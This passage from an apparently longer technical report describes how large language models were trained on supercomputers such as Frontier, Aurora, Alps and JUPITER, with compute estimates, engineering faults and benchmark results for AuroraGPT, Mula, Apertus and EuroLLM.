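Dash and colleagues count each accelerator as two GPUs, so their 3,072 GPUs are 1,536 accelerators, or 384 nodes. The GPUs kept their full speed up to the largest test when the amount of text per step grew in proportion to the number of model copies. When the total was fixed at about 8,000 samples per step, each GPU had less computation to do between data exchanges, and efficiency fell to 90% for the 175-billion-parameter model and 87% for the trillion-parameter one.

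These tests did not produce a usable model. The trillion-parameter model trained for ten steps, and Dash and colleagues write that they never meant to train the models to completion. *Advancing Scientific Research with AI* (Balaprakash, Dash and colleagues, 2024) reports that the large models were trained for 10 to 100 steps. A full run on 20 trillion tokens would need about a million steps, even with the largest batch in the tests (9,600 samples of 2,048 tokens each).

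Full training would take 6 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the measured speed, that is 68 million node-hours, or 34 times the top of INCITE's usual range. On the test's 384 nodes, it would take 20 years.

Using more of the machine would shorten the run, but more copies of the model usually mean a bigger batch of text per step. With very big batches, training can diverge, meaning that the model's predictions get worse instead of better, and ten steps are too few to show whether this will happen. The largest batch that Dash and colleagues knew of in the training of an open model was 16 million tokens, or about 8,000 samples, and their own largest test had already exceeded that.

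The tests showed that an AMD machine could run such models at a respectable speed with mostly existing software. Balaprakash and colleagues concluded in their slides that nobody needs "an army of researchers at a national lab" to train large models on AMD chips. The slides also list trillion-parameter training among Frontier's achievements, a claim that readers can easily misread if they miss the line about the number of steps.

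### The plan for AuroraGPT

Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six Intel accelerators each, 63,744 in all. Each accelerator consists of two 64-gigabyte devices called tiles.

In May 2023, before Aurora was complete, Intel announced that it would work with Argonne and the computer maker HPE on generative AI for science. AI Business' *Intel, HPE to Develop Generative AI Models* reported that the models would have up to a trillion parameters. That November, Intel said that a trillion-parameter model had run on 64 of Aurora's nodes, and four such models at once on 256 nodes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel details supercomputing milestones, upcoming AI chips at SC23* (2023). Some press reports treated these runs as the start of full training. Afifi-Sabet wrote in *The GPT to rule them all* that training had "just begun" and could take months, but also described the 64-node runs as tests.

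A trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of 64 Aurora nodes. Training it takes 16 terabytes, at 16 bytes per parameter, and the nodes' 768 tiles have 49 terabytes between them. *AuroraGPT* (Foster, 2024) gives a speed of about 180 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each tile in matrix multiplication, and assumes that language model training would reach 40% of this. At that rate, 64 nodes would need 69 years to train the model on 20 trillion tokens. The whole of Aurora, running nothing else, would need five months.

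Argonne dates the start of AuroraGPT itself to March 2024. Argonne National Laboratory's *Project Overview* traces the idea to a series of DOE meetings on AI for science, energy and security. By then the plan had become a series of models, each larger than the last or trained on more data. Foster's slides from that month list sizes of 7, 70, 200 and 1,000 billion parameters and three phases:

- text models in 2023/2024
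- models that also handle basic images and other data in 2024/2025
- advanced scientific models of this kind in 2025/2026

Foster called the goal a "general purpose scientific LLM" that would work in several languages and could become a scientific assistant. In his slides, he hypothesized that a sufficiently powerful general model could serve many scientific uses, directly or after adaptation, where a laboratory might otherwise build a separate model for each field.

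Argonne funded the project itself through Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a scheme that lets national laboratories spend part of their budgets on research they choose (Thakur, 2025, *AuroraGPT*). Computing time came from an INCITE award to Rick Stevens, who leads the project, and Ian Foster. The award's description on the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility website gives a range of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters "or more", so by then the trillion-parameter model was no longer in the stated range.

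### General text, papers and agency archives

The team wanted to find out whether scientific data would make a language model better at science. It planned to combine web text and code with material that most developers lacked or had not prepared well. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *LLMs on Aurora* (2025) lists journals, PubMed, government agency archives, and OSTI, the DOE's collection of research reports. Foreman's *AuroraGPT* (2025) gives a target of more than 20 trillion tokens of scientific text and structured data.

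Thakur explains that this material takes so much work because most papers are PDF files, and converting them to text tends to garble formulas and figures. Accurate conversion programs are slow, so the team wrote a program that estimates how difficult each document is to convert, then uses that estimate to choose either a fast method or a slower, more accurate one. The same paper often appears in several archives, so the team also built a faster way to find duplicates among hundreds of millions of documents.

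Databases of molecules or proteins are even harder to turn into training text, because they contain hardly any sentences. Filling in a template for each entry produces millions of nearly identical texts, which a model tends to memorise. The team instead had language models describe each entry, and instructed them to stay close to the recorded facts and use every field.

Little of this seems to have gone into the first model. In *Update README.md*, samforeman names Dolma, a public collection from AI2, as the dataset for a version of AuroraGPT-7B, and Thakur lists Dolma at 2 trillion tokens, the number used in the training run. The AI commentator Alan D. Thompson (2024) counts 57 billion tokens of academic papers among Dolma's 3 trillion, or about 2%. So although a science laboratory trained AuroraGPT-7B, its training data was probably mostly general text.

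### The models that Argonne trained

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team took the design of Meta's Llama 3, though not its parameters, and changed the sizes of the inner layers to suit Aurora's hardware. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* mentions instabilities in early runs that the team had to overcome. The run that succeeded used 64 nodes and 2 trillion tokens:

**6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²² FLOP**

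The published file of a tuned version contains 5.93 billion parameters, which would lower the figure to 7.1 × 10²². At the efficiency Foster assumed, the run would take about 27,000 node-hours, or 18 days on 64 nodes.

Foreman's December 2025 slides describe a smaller model, AuroraGPT-2B, which the team trained twice on 7 trillion tokens, once on 256 nodes and once on 520. Each run also comes to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 2 billion parameters × 7 trillion tokens), and both stayed stable to the end.

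Loading data caused one delay. Before training starts, software has to build an index of where in the files to find the text for each batch, in the right mixture of sources. The original program did this on a single device and took about an hour for 2 trillion tokens. That is short compared with a training run of several weeks, but the developers had to wait for it every time they tested a change to the data pipeline at scale. They cut the time to two minutes by spreading the work over many devices.

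### Evaluation and release

The evaluation team developed EAIRA, a method that combines multiple-choice questions, open questions, complete research tasks and studies of how scientists use models in their work. One set of multiple-choice questions covers astronomy. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 4,425 questions, five on each of 885 review articles, and people checked 200 of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, and the best models soon came close to the maximum score. A harder test, SciCode, contains 80 programming problems from research, split into 338 smaller ones.

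In the largest exercise, on 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tested AI models on problems from their own fields. They submitted more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 answers. A physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory credited OpenAI's o3-mini-high with helping to derive an equation for a previously unsolved model of magnetism-like interactions, despite "quite a few errors".

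All the models in that exercise came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thakur says one purpose of the evaluation work is to compare other models with AuroraGPT, but the scientific results in his slides are only for other developers' models. Thompson reports that in July 2024 Argonne planned to train two similar 7-billion-parameter models, one with added scientific data and one without. Comparing them would have directly tested the project's central idea. Foreman's slides from December 2025 show how the prediction error fell during training but don't include this comparison.

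Outsiders can download an instruction-tuned version of AuroraGPT-7B from Hugging Face, which Argonne National Laboratory trained on Tulu 3, a set of example conversations from AI2. The model had 26 downloads in a month, and its page still has the template heading "Model Card for Model ID". Argonne also offers AuroraGPT through an online service for scientists, alongside Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, according to Lab Manager's *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*. Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) names eight other national laboratories whose researchers can use the service.

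The service may be the project's more useful product. By September 2025 it had handled over 8.7 million requests, and it offered about 30 models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so Argonne's scientists could use an open model far larger than the ones their laboratory had trained.

### Why the models stayed small

| | Plan in 2024 | Reported by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion, then 70 billion, 200 billion and 1 trillion | 2 billion and 7 billion |
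| Training data | General text plus over 20 trillion tokens of scientific data | 2 trillion and 7 trillion tokens |
| Types of data | Text, then images, tables and measurements | Text |

Foreman calls the work "incredibly difficult in practice" for several reasons. Aurora's hardware, design and software were all new, and the standard training programs did not support them well. A run on the full machine would involve more than 10,000 nodes and 100,000 devices, and unexpected faults appear as the number grows. The network can slow down, and so can the shared file system when other users are busy. Developers also have to choose among a huge number of possible settings, and testing each one takes computing time.

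The original schedule called for text models in 2023/2024, but Argonne did not open Aurora to researchers generally until January 2025, as insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025) reports. The AuroraGPT team had earlier access, while the system was still being completed.

A shortage of computing time is a weaker explanation. At Foster's assumed efficiency, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 270,000 node-hours, and a 400-billion-parameter model would take 1.5 million node-hours. Both are within the range of a single INCITE award. The actual total would be higher, since trial runs and failures can use more time than the final run, as they did for BLOOM. But the 70-billion-parameter model was feasible on paper, and the obstacles the team describes are in the software, the data and the machine's reliability.

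The DOE has since started a new open-models effort under the Genesis Mission, with the company Arcee AI as a partner.

### Intel's Mula models

Vooturi and colleagues at Intel made more progress with those obstacles. They wrote a new training program for Aurora and used it to train Mula-1B and the mixture-of-experts model Mula-7B-A1B on 256 nodes, or 3,072 tiles. They copied the designs of AI2's OLMo and OLMoE models and used AI2's published data so they could check their work against a known result.

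| Model | Passes over the 4 trillion tokens | MMLU (exam questions) | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mula-1B | 1 | 25.9 | 60.3 |
| Mula-7B-A1B | 1 | 47.3 | 67.0 |
| OLMoE (AI2) | 1.3 | 50.5 | 68.5 |

The two runs each used about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, but the mixture-of-experts model, Mula-7B-A1B, did much better. It matched Mula-1B's final average score after about 500 billion tokens, an eighth of the run. On MMLU, which has four answer choices per question, Mula-1B never did better than guessing, while Mula-7B-A1B began to improve after about a trillion tokens. Mula-7B-A1B still scored slightly below OLMoE, which may be because OLMoE trained for longer. When Vooturi and colleagues compared saved versions of Mula-7B-A1B and OLMoE from different stages of training, the scores followed each other closely, which is good evidence that the new software trained the model correctly.

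They also built models with 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters but stopped training each at 100 billion tokens, because they only wanted to show that the software could handle models of these sizes. The largest uses 10 billion of its parameters per token, so its run took 6 × 10 billion × 100 billion = 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP. Mula-1B, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters, took five times as much compute.

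Vooturi and colleagues used the same 220-billion-parameter model for the scaling test, increasing the hardware from 384 tiles to 12,288, nearly a tenth of Aurora. Efficiency dropped by 3% at 768 tiles, fell to about 90% beyond a thousand and then stayed there. They suspected that some experts were receiving more text than others and delaying the rest, but efficiency followed the same pattern when they forced an even distribution. The batch size grew with the number of tiles, so the test does not answer the question Dash and colleagues had raised about how well a long run would go with very large batches.

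Much of the effort went into handling faults that a short test might never reveal. A crashed node is easy to notice, but a node can also keep running while it produces invalid numbers, which then spread to every copy of the model and into the saved checkpoints. The new program checks each device for such numbers and, if it finds any, stops the run and replaces the node. It also saves the parameters alone at regular intervals, which takes an eighth of the space of a full checkpoint, so that the team can go back to a point before training went wrong. The system could hang when thousands of devices tried to load the model from the file system at once, so the program now loads it once and passes it on over the network.

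Intel made Aurora's accelerators, so it has an interest in showing that they can train language models. Still, a 4-trillion-token training run whose result matches a published model is much stronger evidence that they can than the 2023 demonstrations were.

### How much of Aurora a model can use

Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025), in *AERIS*, used 10,080 nodes, nearly all of Aurora, for a weather model and sustained 10.21 exaflops, mostly in 16-bit arithmetic. They divided each global weather map into windows and gave the windows to different nodes, which let them use more nodes without increasing the batch size. At that speed, Aurora would complete the arithmetic for training AuroraGPT-7B in 2.3 hours. Language models have no such windows, and their developers used 64 to 520 nodes for the long runs.

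The sizes of the runs are therefore a poor guide to the size of the machine:

| Run | Parameters used per token, billions | Tokens, billions | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, largest model | 22.4 | 257 | 3.5 × 10²² |
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 | 2,000 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| AuroraGPT-2B, each run | 2 | 7,000 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Mula-1B | 1.3 | 4,000 | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Mula-7B-A1B | 1.3 | 4,000 | 3.1 × 10²² |
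| Mula-220B-A10B, stopped early | 10 | 100 | 6.0 × 10²¹ |

Based on Foster's measured speed, Aurora performs about 23 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, equivalent to about 23,000 H100s and five times LUMI's total. A limit on cluster size would count all of this capacity, even if the only language model on the machine had 2 billion parameters. A rule based on parameter count would single out the trillion-parameter test on Frontier. But ten steps at that test's largest batch size take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a seventieth of the compute used to train AuroraGPT-7B.

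## 2025–2026: Apertus on Alps and the first language model projects on JUPITER

In 2025 the Swiss AI Initiative trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, using about sixteen times as much compute as BLOOM. In the initiative, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich work with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre that runs Alps. They named the model Apertus, Latin for "open", and released it that September with an 8-billion-parameter version, the training code and the means to rebuild the training data. JUPITER, which uses the same kind of chip as Alps but has more than twice as many, opened in Germany the same month.

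### Dividing Alps into separate clusters

Alps and JUPITER both use NVIDIA's GH200 chip, which combines an H100-generation GPU with a CPU. Alps has 2,688 nodes with four GH200s each, or 10,752 in all. This is about 10,800 H100-equivalents, more than twice LUMI's total.

Supercomputing centres usually install one set of software for all their users. CSCS instead developed a system called vCluster, which divides Alps into several clusters that behave like separate machines. It has three layers, as Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. The first starts the nodes with a minimal operating system and sorts them into groups. The second installs the programs each group needs, and the third provides the tools researchers use, such as the job queue. To move a node from the climate cluster to the AI cluster, engineers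 change its label and reconfigure it. They still do this manually, but they don't have to change any cabling.

The AI cluster, called Clariden, had about 1,500 nodes during the Apertus run, more than half of the GH200 nodes in Alps. A smaller cluster with older A100 chips handled data preparation and testing. The division let CSCS change low-level settings for Apertus without disturbing other users, and postpone updates on the Apertus nodes while installing them elsewhere.

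It also made it easier to shift capacity between projects. CSCS lent Apertus extra GPUs to meet the release deadline. When urgent work filled most of Alps, CSCS guaranteed the project only enough capacity to keep going. Some of that work was for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for achievements in supercomputing.

### Data and training recipe

Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages they may copy. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they copy the page. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter rule. If a site's file blocked any of a list of well-known AI crawlers in January 2025, they removed the site's text from all earlier copies, back to 2013. This reduced the main English collection from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion and the multilingual one from 47 trillion to 45 trillion.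 The loss was small in volume, but token counts do not measure the quality of the missing text.

About 40% of the final 15 trillion tokens were in languages other than English. The team counts 1,811 languages, but all those outside the top 40 together supply 2.4% of the documents in the multilingual collection. From this collection, the team kept only the best 10% or 33% of documents for 20 languages with plenty of text, such as Russian and German, and took a random sample for the others. The report on the next version of Apertus gives a lower figure, over 1,000 languages.

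The team used a method called Goldfish loss to stop the model from reciting its training text. Normally, a model is trained to predict every token, but Goldfish loss skips 2% of them. Whether a token is skipped depends on the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are skipped every time a passage recurs, and the model is never trained to predict them. In the team's tests, the model did not memorise passages even after training on them 128 times.

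The team also changed the optimiser and one of the mathematical functions in each layer. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, the new recipe needed 30% to 40% fewer tokens than a standard one to reach the same prediction error.

The team originally planned to train on 9 trillion tokens but extended this to 15 trillion during the run. The 70-billion-parameter model started on 2,048 GPUs with 8.4 million tokens per step. After 4.4 trillion tokens, the team doubled both the GPU count and the batch size. The new batch of 16.8 million tokens was slightly larger than any Dash and colleagues knew of in an open model when they ran their tests on Frontier. Training remained stable for the remaining 10.6 trillion tokens. The tests on Frontier and Aurora had not included such a long run at a very large batch size.

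### What broke during the run

Large-scale training lasted from March to early August 2025, first for the 70-billion-parameter model and then for the smaller one. In the early runs on 2,048 GPUs, jobs restarted often, and training speed varied even when nobody had changed the model or its settings.

Storage was one of the main causes. The training text took up 63 terabytes, in about 2,800 files, on a hard-disk system that other projects also used. When those projects were busy, the GPUs had to wait for text. The engineers moved the text to flash storage, which handles many small reads better, and kept the hard disks for checkpoints, which are long continuous writes. The storage problems came back when training of the 8-billion-parameter model began. Each GPU processed nearly ten times as many tokens a second with the smaller model, so the run put more load on the storage even though it used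 fewer nodes.

Other faults came from the GH200 itself, in which the processor and the GPU can use each other's memory. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory, and on Alps some of these copies ended up in GPU memory. A defect prevented the system from clearing them, so training ran out of memory on unpredictable nodes. CSCS began deleting the copies before each job and rejecting any node with less than 90% of its GPU memory available. An NVIDIA driver feature that moved frequently used data onto the GPU also slowed some processor cores, so the engineers switched it off until NVIDIA had fixed it.

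Another bug, in Linux, crashed nodes during long jobs. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest version that had passed testing for Alps still contained the bug. The engineers got around it by modifying the GPU driver.

Small control messages on the network were getting stuck behind bulk data. The engineers moved them into a separate class of traffic and combined many small exchanges between GPUs into fewer large ones. They also found that a faulty NVIDIA software library occasionally crashed when a job started. The crash was too rare to reproduce on a few nodes, but the largest jobs were almost certain to fail at startup because of it.

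With the faults fixed, each of the 4,096 GPUs processed 723 tokens a second, 80% of the speed per GPU in a test with 32 GPUs and the same total batch size. Because something failed every few hours, the team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at this speed. A storm also interrupted training when it cut off the water from Lake Lugano that cools Alps.

The training had fewer numerical problems than engineering problems. The 70-billion-parameter run produced an invalid number only once, probably because of a hardware fault, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint. In an experiment with the smaller model, the team switched most of the large matrix multiplications from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers after about 8 trillion tokens, which made training 26% faster. About 300 billion tokens later, the prediction error rose sharply, and the team returned to 16 bits. Hernández-Cano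 and some of his colleagues have since made 8-bit training more stable by rearranging the model's layers.

### Checking the size of the run

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the first formula gives:

**6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

The developers' figure is 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. They counted the operations in each part of the model, including those that compare each token with earlier tokens, which the simple formula leaves out. The two results differ by 7%.

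Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the main run took around 6 million GPU-hours. At the chip's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, that would provide 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so utilisation was about 30%. The measured speed of 723 tokens a second per GPU gives a similar figure. It corresponds to 304 trillion useful operations a second, or 31% of the peak, and at that rate 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours.

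The 6 million GPU-hours exclude failures, downtime, model loading and the slow early period. The team estimates that repeating the run on a working system would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. That is about 9% of a year's time on all the GH200s in Alps. Counting all of those hours lowers overall utilisation to 20%. An inspector who knew only how long the project had occupied the GPUs, and assumed the usual 30% utilisation, would overestimate the training compute by half.

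The energy estimate of about 5 gigawatt-hours comes from running 4,096 GH200 modules for 90 days at 560 watts each. It covers only the modules, not cooling or storage.

### The cost to other users of Alps

The most serious risk to other researchers came from preparing the data. To find out which websites had opted out, project members sent huge numbers of requests for robots.txt files from inside CSCS. The centre's internet connection carries 400 gigabits a second, enough to overload an internet provider. Several providers raised alarms because the traffic looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with requests to knock it offline.

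The project was trying to respect the wishes of website owners, but it put other users' work at risk because everyone on Alps shares the same few public internet addresses. If providers had blocked those addresses, Coles and colleagues note, unrelated scientific projects would have lost access to services they depended on. CSCS has since tightened its rules and its monitoring.

Collecting images for the next version put the shared address at risk again. Many image collections are only lists of links, so the software has to fetch each picture from its original site. Some of those sites were on security blocklists, and repeated attempts to reach them created the risk, according to Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*. CSCS now filters such traffic. Storage was also a problem, because one collection of images and text took up about 700 terabytes before compression.

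Converting the text of the first version into tokens took only about 60 node-hours, but this and the tests before it put so much load on the shared file system that other users temporarily had trouble using it.

Apertus also used computing time that other projects could have had. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, concedes that the allocation "is not without debate", as Ibrahim (2026) puts it in the Swissinfo article *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

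### Results against company models

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the post-trained Apertus models with other models available in 2025. All figures are percentages. The first three models in the table are fully open, meaning their developers published the data and code as well as the weights, and the others have open weights only.

| Model | Exam questions, English | Exam questions, many languages | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming | Swiss facts |
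|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 62.7 | 77.6 | 30.8 | 73.0 | 67.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 60.9 | 55.7 | 62.9 | 18.2 | 67.0 | 63.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B (AI2) | 77.9 | 61.3 | 88.2 | 44.3 | 69.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 83.6 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 71.1 | 89.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 87.5 | 77.8 | 94.8 | 60.3 | 95.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 86.6 | 77.7 | 88.6 | 67.8 | 95.4 | 70.0 |

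Of the fully open models compared, Apertus 70B scored highest on multilingual exam questions and on questions about Switzerland, which the Apertus team had written itself in English and the four national languages. Company models of similar size were far ahead in mathematics and programming. They also did better on the Swiss questions, so Apertus 70B fell short if a national model is meant to know more about its country than foreign models do.

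The model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus*, is more favourable. It calls the results comparable to those of "models trained behind closed doors", citing tests of general language understanding on which the pretrained Apertus 70B averages 67.5, Llama 3.1 70B 67.3 and Qwen2.5 72B 69.8. On the technical report's tests of factual knowledge, however, Apertus averages 58.9, Llama 66.7 and Qwen 72.5. Apertus was still a large advance on the earlier Finnish model, Poro 34B, which averages 37.5 on the same factual tests.

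Meta also trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the two pretraining runs were almost the same size, and a lack of compute does not explain the gap between Apertus and Llama. The Apertus team points to post-training as one reason. Unlike Apertus, most competing models had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which improves performance in mathematics and programming.

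Pretraining may also have contributed to the problem. Apertus 70B took almost nine times as much compute as Apertus 8B, yet after pretraining it scored only two points higher on factual knowledge. It also did not improve as expected near the end of the run, when developers reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect they set this rate too low from the start. They write that the tight schedule left no time to test other values at scale.

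Outsiders often judged Apertus harshly at launch, and some users called it "unusable". Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release.

### Apertus 1.5

The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It continued pretraining existing models, as the Finnish group had done for Poro 2, but started from its own. The 70-billion-parameter model received another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one another 4 trillion. For the large model, this took 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train BLOOM.

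The new models accept images and sound as well as text, but reply only in text. Before training, a separate program turns each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 131,072 codes, and another turns each second of sound into 40 codes. The language model treats the codes as extra tokens in its vocabulary. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens and a minute of speech becomes 2,400. Because the conversion happens once, in advance, training was as fast as with text alone, at about 5,500 tokens a second per GPU for the small model. Images and sound made up about 45% of the new training material for the 70-billion-parameter model.

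Adding such material can damage a model's command of language, so the team trained the model in stages. They began with images and recordings without captions or transcripts, mixed with ordinary text, and then paired them with captions and transcripts. Later stages increased the amount the model can take in at once from 65,536 to 262,144 tokens. In post-training, the team added reinforcement learning, which the first version lacked, and an optional thinking mode in which the model reasons before it answers. This mode raises the small model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

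Xu and colleagues report improvements on nearly every test. The 8-billion-parameter version now leads fully open models of its size in knowledge and following instructions. It also follows instructions better than all the open-weight company models in the comparison. Specialised models are still better at recognising what is in a picture and at transcribing English.

Two companies that tested the release told Ibrahim that it had improved but still had gaps. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages, but considers it behind other open-weight models at carrying out multi-step tasks on its own. Liip, a Zurich agency, tried it in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Apertus 1.5 gave more useful answers than its predecessor and was more likely to indicate that it lacked information. But it was weaker than commercial models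 on Liip's most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of the answer. Liip had not yet used it for a client.

Apertus users tend to value control over their data. The canton of Ticino runs it in-house to translate sensitive government documents, according to CSCS (2026), and the Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages because it wanted to know exactly what was in the training data. By September 2026, people had downloaded the models more than four million times, and Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments.

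Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the CSCS announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The team nevertheless plans larger changes. Public AI, which offers Apertus to users abroad, promises version 2 in "months, not years" in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), and Ibrahim reports that it is officially scheduled for 2027.

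### JUPITER and the other European projects

JUPITER is at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. It has roughly 24,000 GH200s, equivalent to about 24,000 H100s, which is close to the figure for Aurora. At the speed per GPU that the Swiss team reached, training Apertus 70B on all of JUPITER would take 5.8 million GPU-hours ÷ 24,000 GPUs ≈ 240 hours, or ten days. An actual run would take longer, because efficiency falls as more GPUs work on the same model and because failures interrupt training.

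Some of the Swiss engineering work on Alps should also be useful on JUPITER, because the memory and driver faults on Alps came from the GH200 and its software, which both machines have. The network repairs will help less, since JUPITER uses InfiniBand and Alps uses HPE's Slingshot.

It is harder to establish which language models researchers have trained on JUPITER. An award of computing time or a plan to use the machine does not amount to a finished model, as the early announcements about Aurora showed. Four European efforts are the likeliest sources of one:

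- The German project OpenGPT-X released Teuken-7B in 2024, a model for the 24 official languages of the EU. It trained the model at Jülich, but on the older JUWELS machine. Any model from JUPITER would have to come from its successors.
- TrustLLM, an EU-funded project that Linköping University in Sweden coordinates, develops models for the Germanic languages.
- OpenEuroLLM has the broadest aim, since it covers all the official EU languages, but its award of 1.5 million GPU-hours was on LUMI.
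- Researchers at the University of Edinburgh work on synthetic data, which is text that existing models write so that developers can train new ones on it. Much of the computing in such a project goes into running models, and its main product may be a dataset.

It is unclear whether any of these groups has finished training a large language model on JUPITER itself. For now, the machine is therefore important for language models because of its capacity rather than a documented training run like the one on Alps.

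EuroLLM, a project with partners in Portugal, Britain and several other countries, has a clearer record. It used MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, another EuroHPC machine, to train models with 9 and 22 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens each. The standard formula gives the following comparison:

| Model | Machine | Parameters, billions | Tokens, trillions | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
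| Teuken-7B, first version | JUWELS | 7 | 4 | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| EuroLLM-9B | MareNostrum 5 | 9 | 4 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5 | 22 | 4 | 5.3 × 10²³ |
| Apertus 8B | Alps | 8 | 15 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Apertus 70B | Alps | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, continued pretraining only | Alps | 8 | 4 | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, continued pretraining only | Alps | 70 | 2 | 8.4 × 10²³ |

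The first Apertus 70B took about twelve times as much compute to train as EuroLLM-22B. In the Swiss team's own tests, Apertus scored higher on multilingual exam questions (62.7 against 56.9), but a preview version of EuroLLM-22B scored higher on competition mathematics (38.0 against 30.8) and programming (75.2 against 73.0).

### One model on three supercomputers

Few research groups can get millions of GPU-hours on one machine. Many have smaller allocations on several machines, with different chips, separate queues and no shared storage. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) tried to combine such allocations in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*. They trained one model on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee, which are up to 7,400 kilometres apart.

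Ordinary data parallelism needs an exchange after every step, which is far too often for a link across the Atlantic. The team used a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy for many steps before contacting the others:

1. Every site starts from the same parameters and trains alone for 100 steps.
2. It sends a central server the difference between its new parameters and the old ones.
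3. The server averages the differences, giving more weight to sites that processed more tokens, and adds some momentum from earlier rounds.
4. The sites download the result and begin the next round.

Sites can join or leave between rounds. If only one site is running, the server accepts its changes in full. If a site returns with work based on an outdated copy of the model, the server rejects that work.

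The team also had to prevent two sites from training on the same text, and to avoid losing text when a site dropped out. A coordinator assigns each site a few blocks of text at a time. Each site sends regular signals that it is still working, and if they stop, the coordinator reassigns its blocks to another site. In one run of almost 24 hours, sites dropped out four times. The coordinator took back 25 of the 2,070 blocks it had assigned, and no block was lost or counted twice. When Frontier's first job crashed with nine blocks assigned to it, LUMI took over five of them and Frontier's next job processed the other four.

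This flexibility came at a price in quality and time. The team measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain the model is about the next token, so that lower is better:

| Training | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Snellius alone | 28.2 | 5 hours 41 minutes |
| Snellius and LUMI | 37.5 | 19 hours 48 minutes |
| Snellius, LUMI and Frontier | 34.7 | – |

Training on Snellius alone with a higher learning rate lowered the perplexity further, to 24.5. The run with three sites did better than the one with two. In the three-site run, LUMI and Frontier trained jointly and then stopped, and Snellius finished alone. Part of the improvement may come from that last stage, when there were no separate copies of the model to reconcile.

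Exchanging parameters and saving checkpoints took about 110 seconds per round, regardless of the round's length. This was 32% of the total time with 100 steps per round and 5.7% with 1,000. Palanciyan and colleagues emphasise the lower figure, but they measured it with two copies of the model, both on LUMI, and the perplexity results come from other runs. Longer rounds also let the copies drift further apart, so a run with 1,000 steps per round might have produced a worse model.

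The team also wrote a scheduling program that checks each site's queue to see how soon a job could start and plans the run accordingly. In a simulation, it shortened training by 18% to 43% compared with waiting until both Snellius and LUMI were free. In the 43% case, the best plan was to use only Snellius, which finished all the work before LUMI's queue had cleared.

The experiment was much smaller than the other public runs. It trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion tokens, using a tokenizer from OpenEuroLLM. Each site contributed the equivalent of a single node. Training took roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/440,000 of the compute used for Apertus 70B.

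The test model's parameters took up 1.32 gibibytes in each message. A 70-billion-parameter model's would take up about a hundred times as much, and each exchange would last more than two and a half hours if the transfer time grew in proportion. Faster connections would shorten this, but every site would also need enough GPUs to hold and train a complete copy of the model. For Apertus 70B, the smallest number that worked in the Swiss tests was 32.

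## November 2025–2026: the Genesis Mission's machines and company partners

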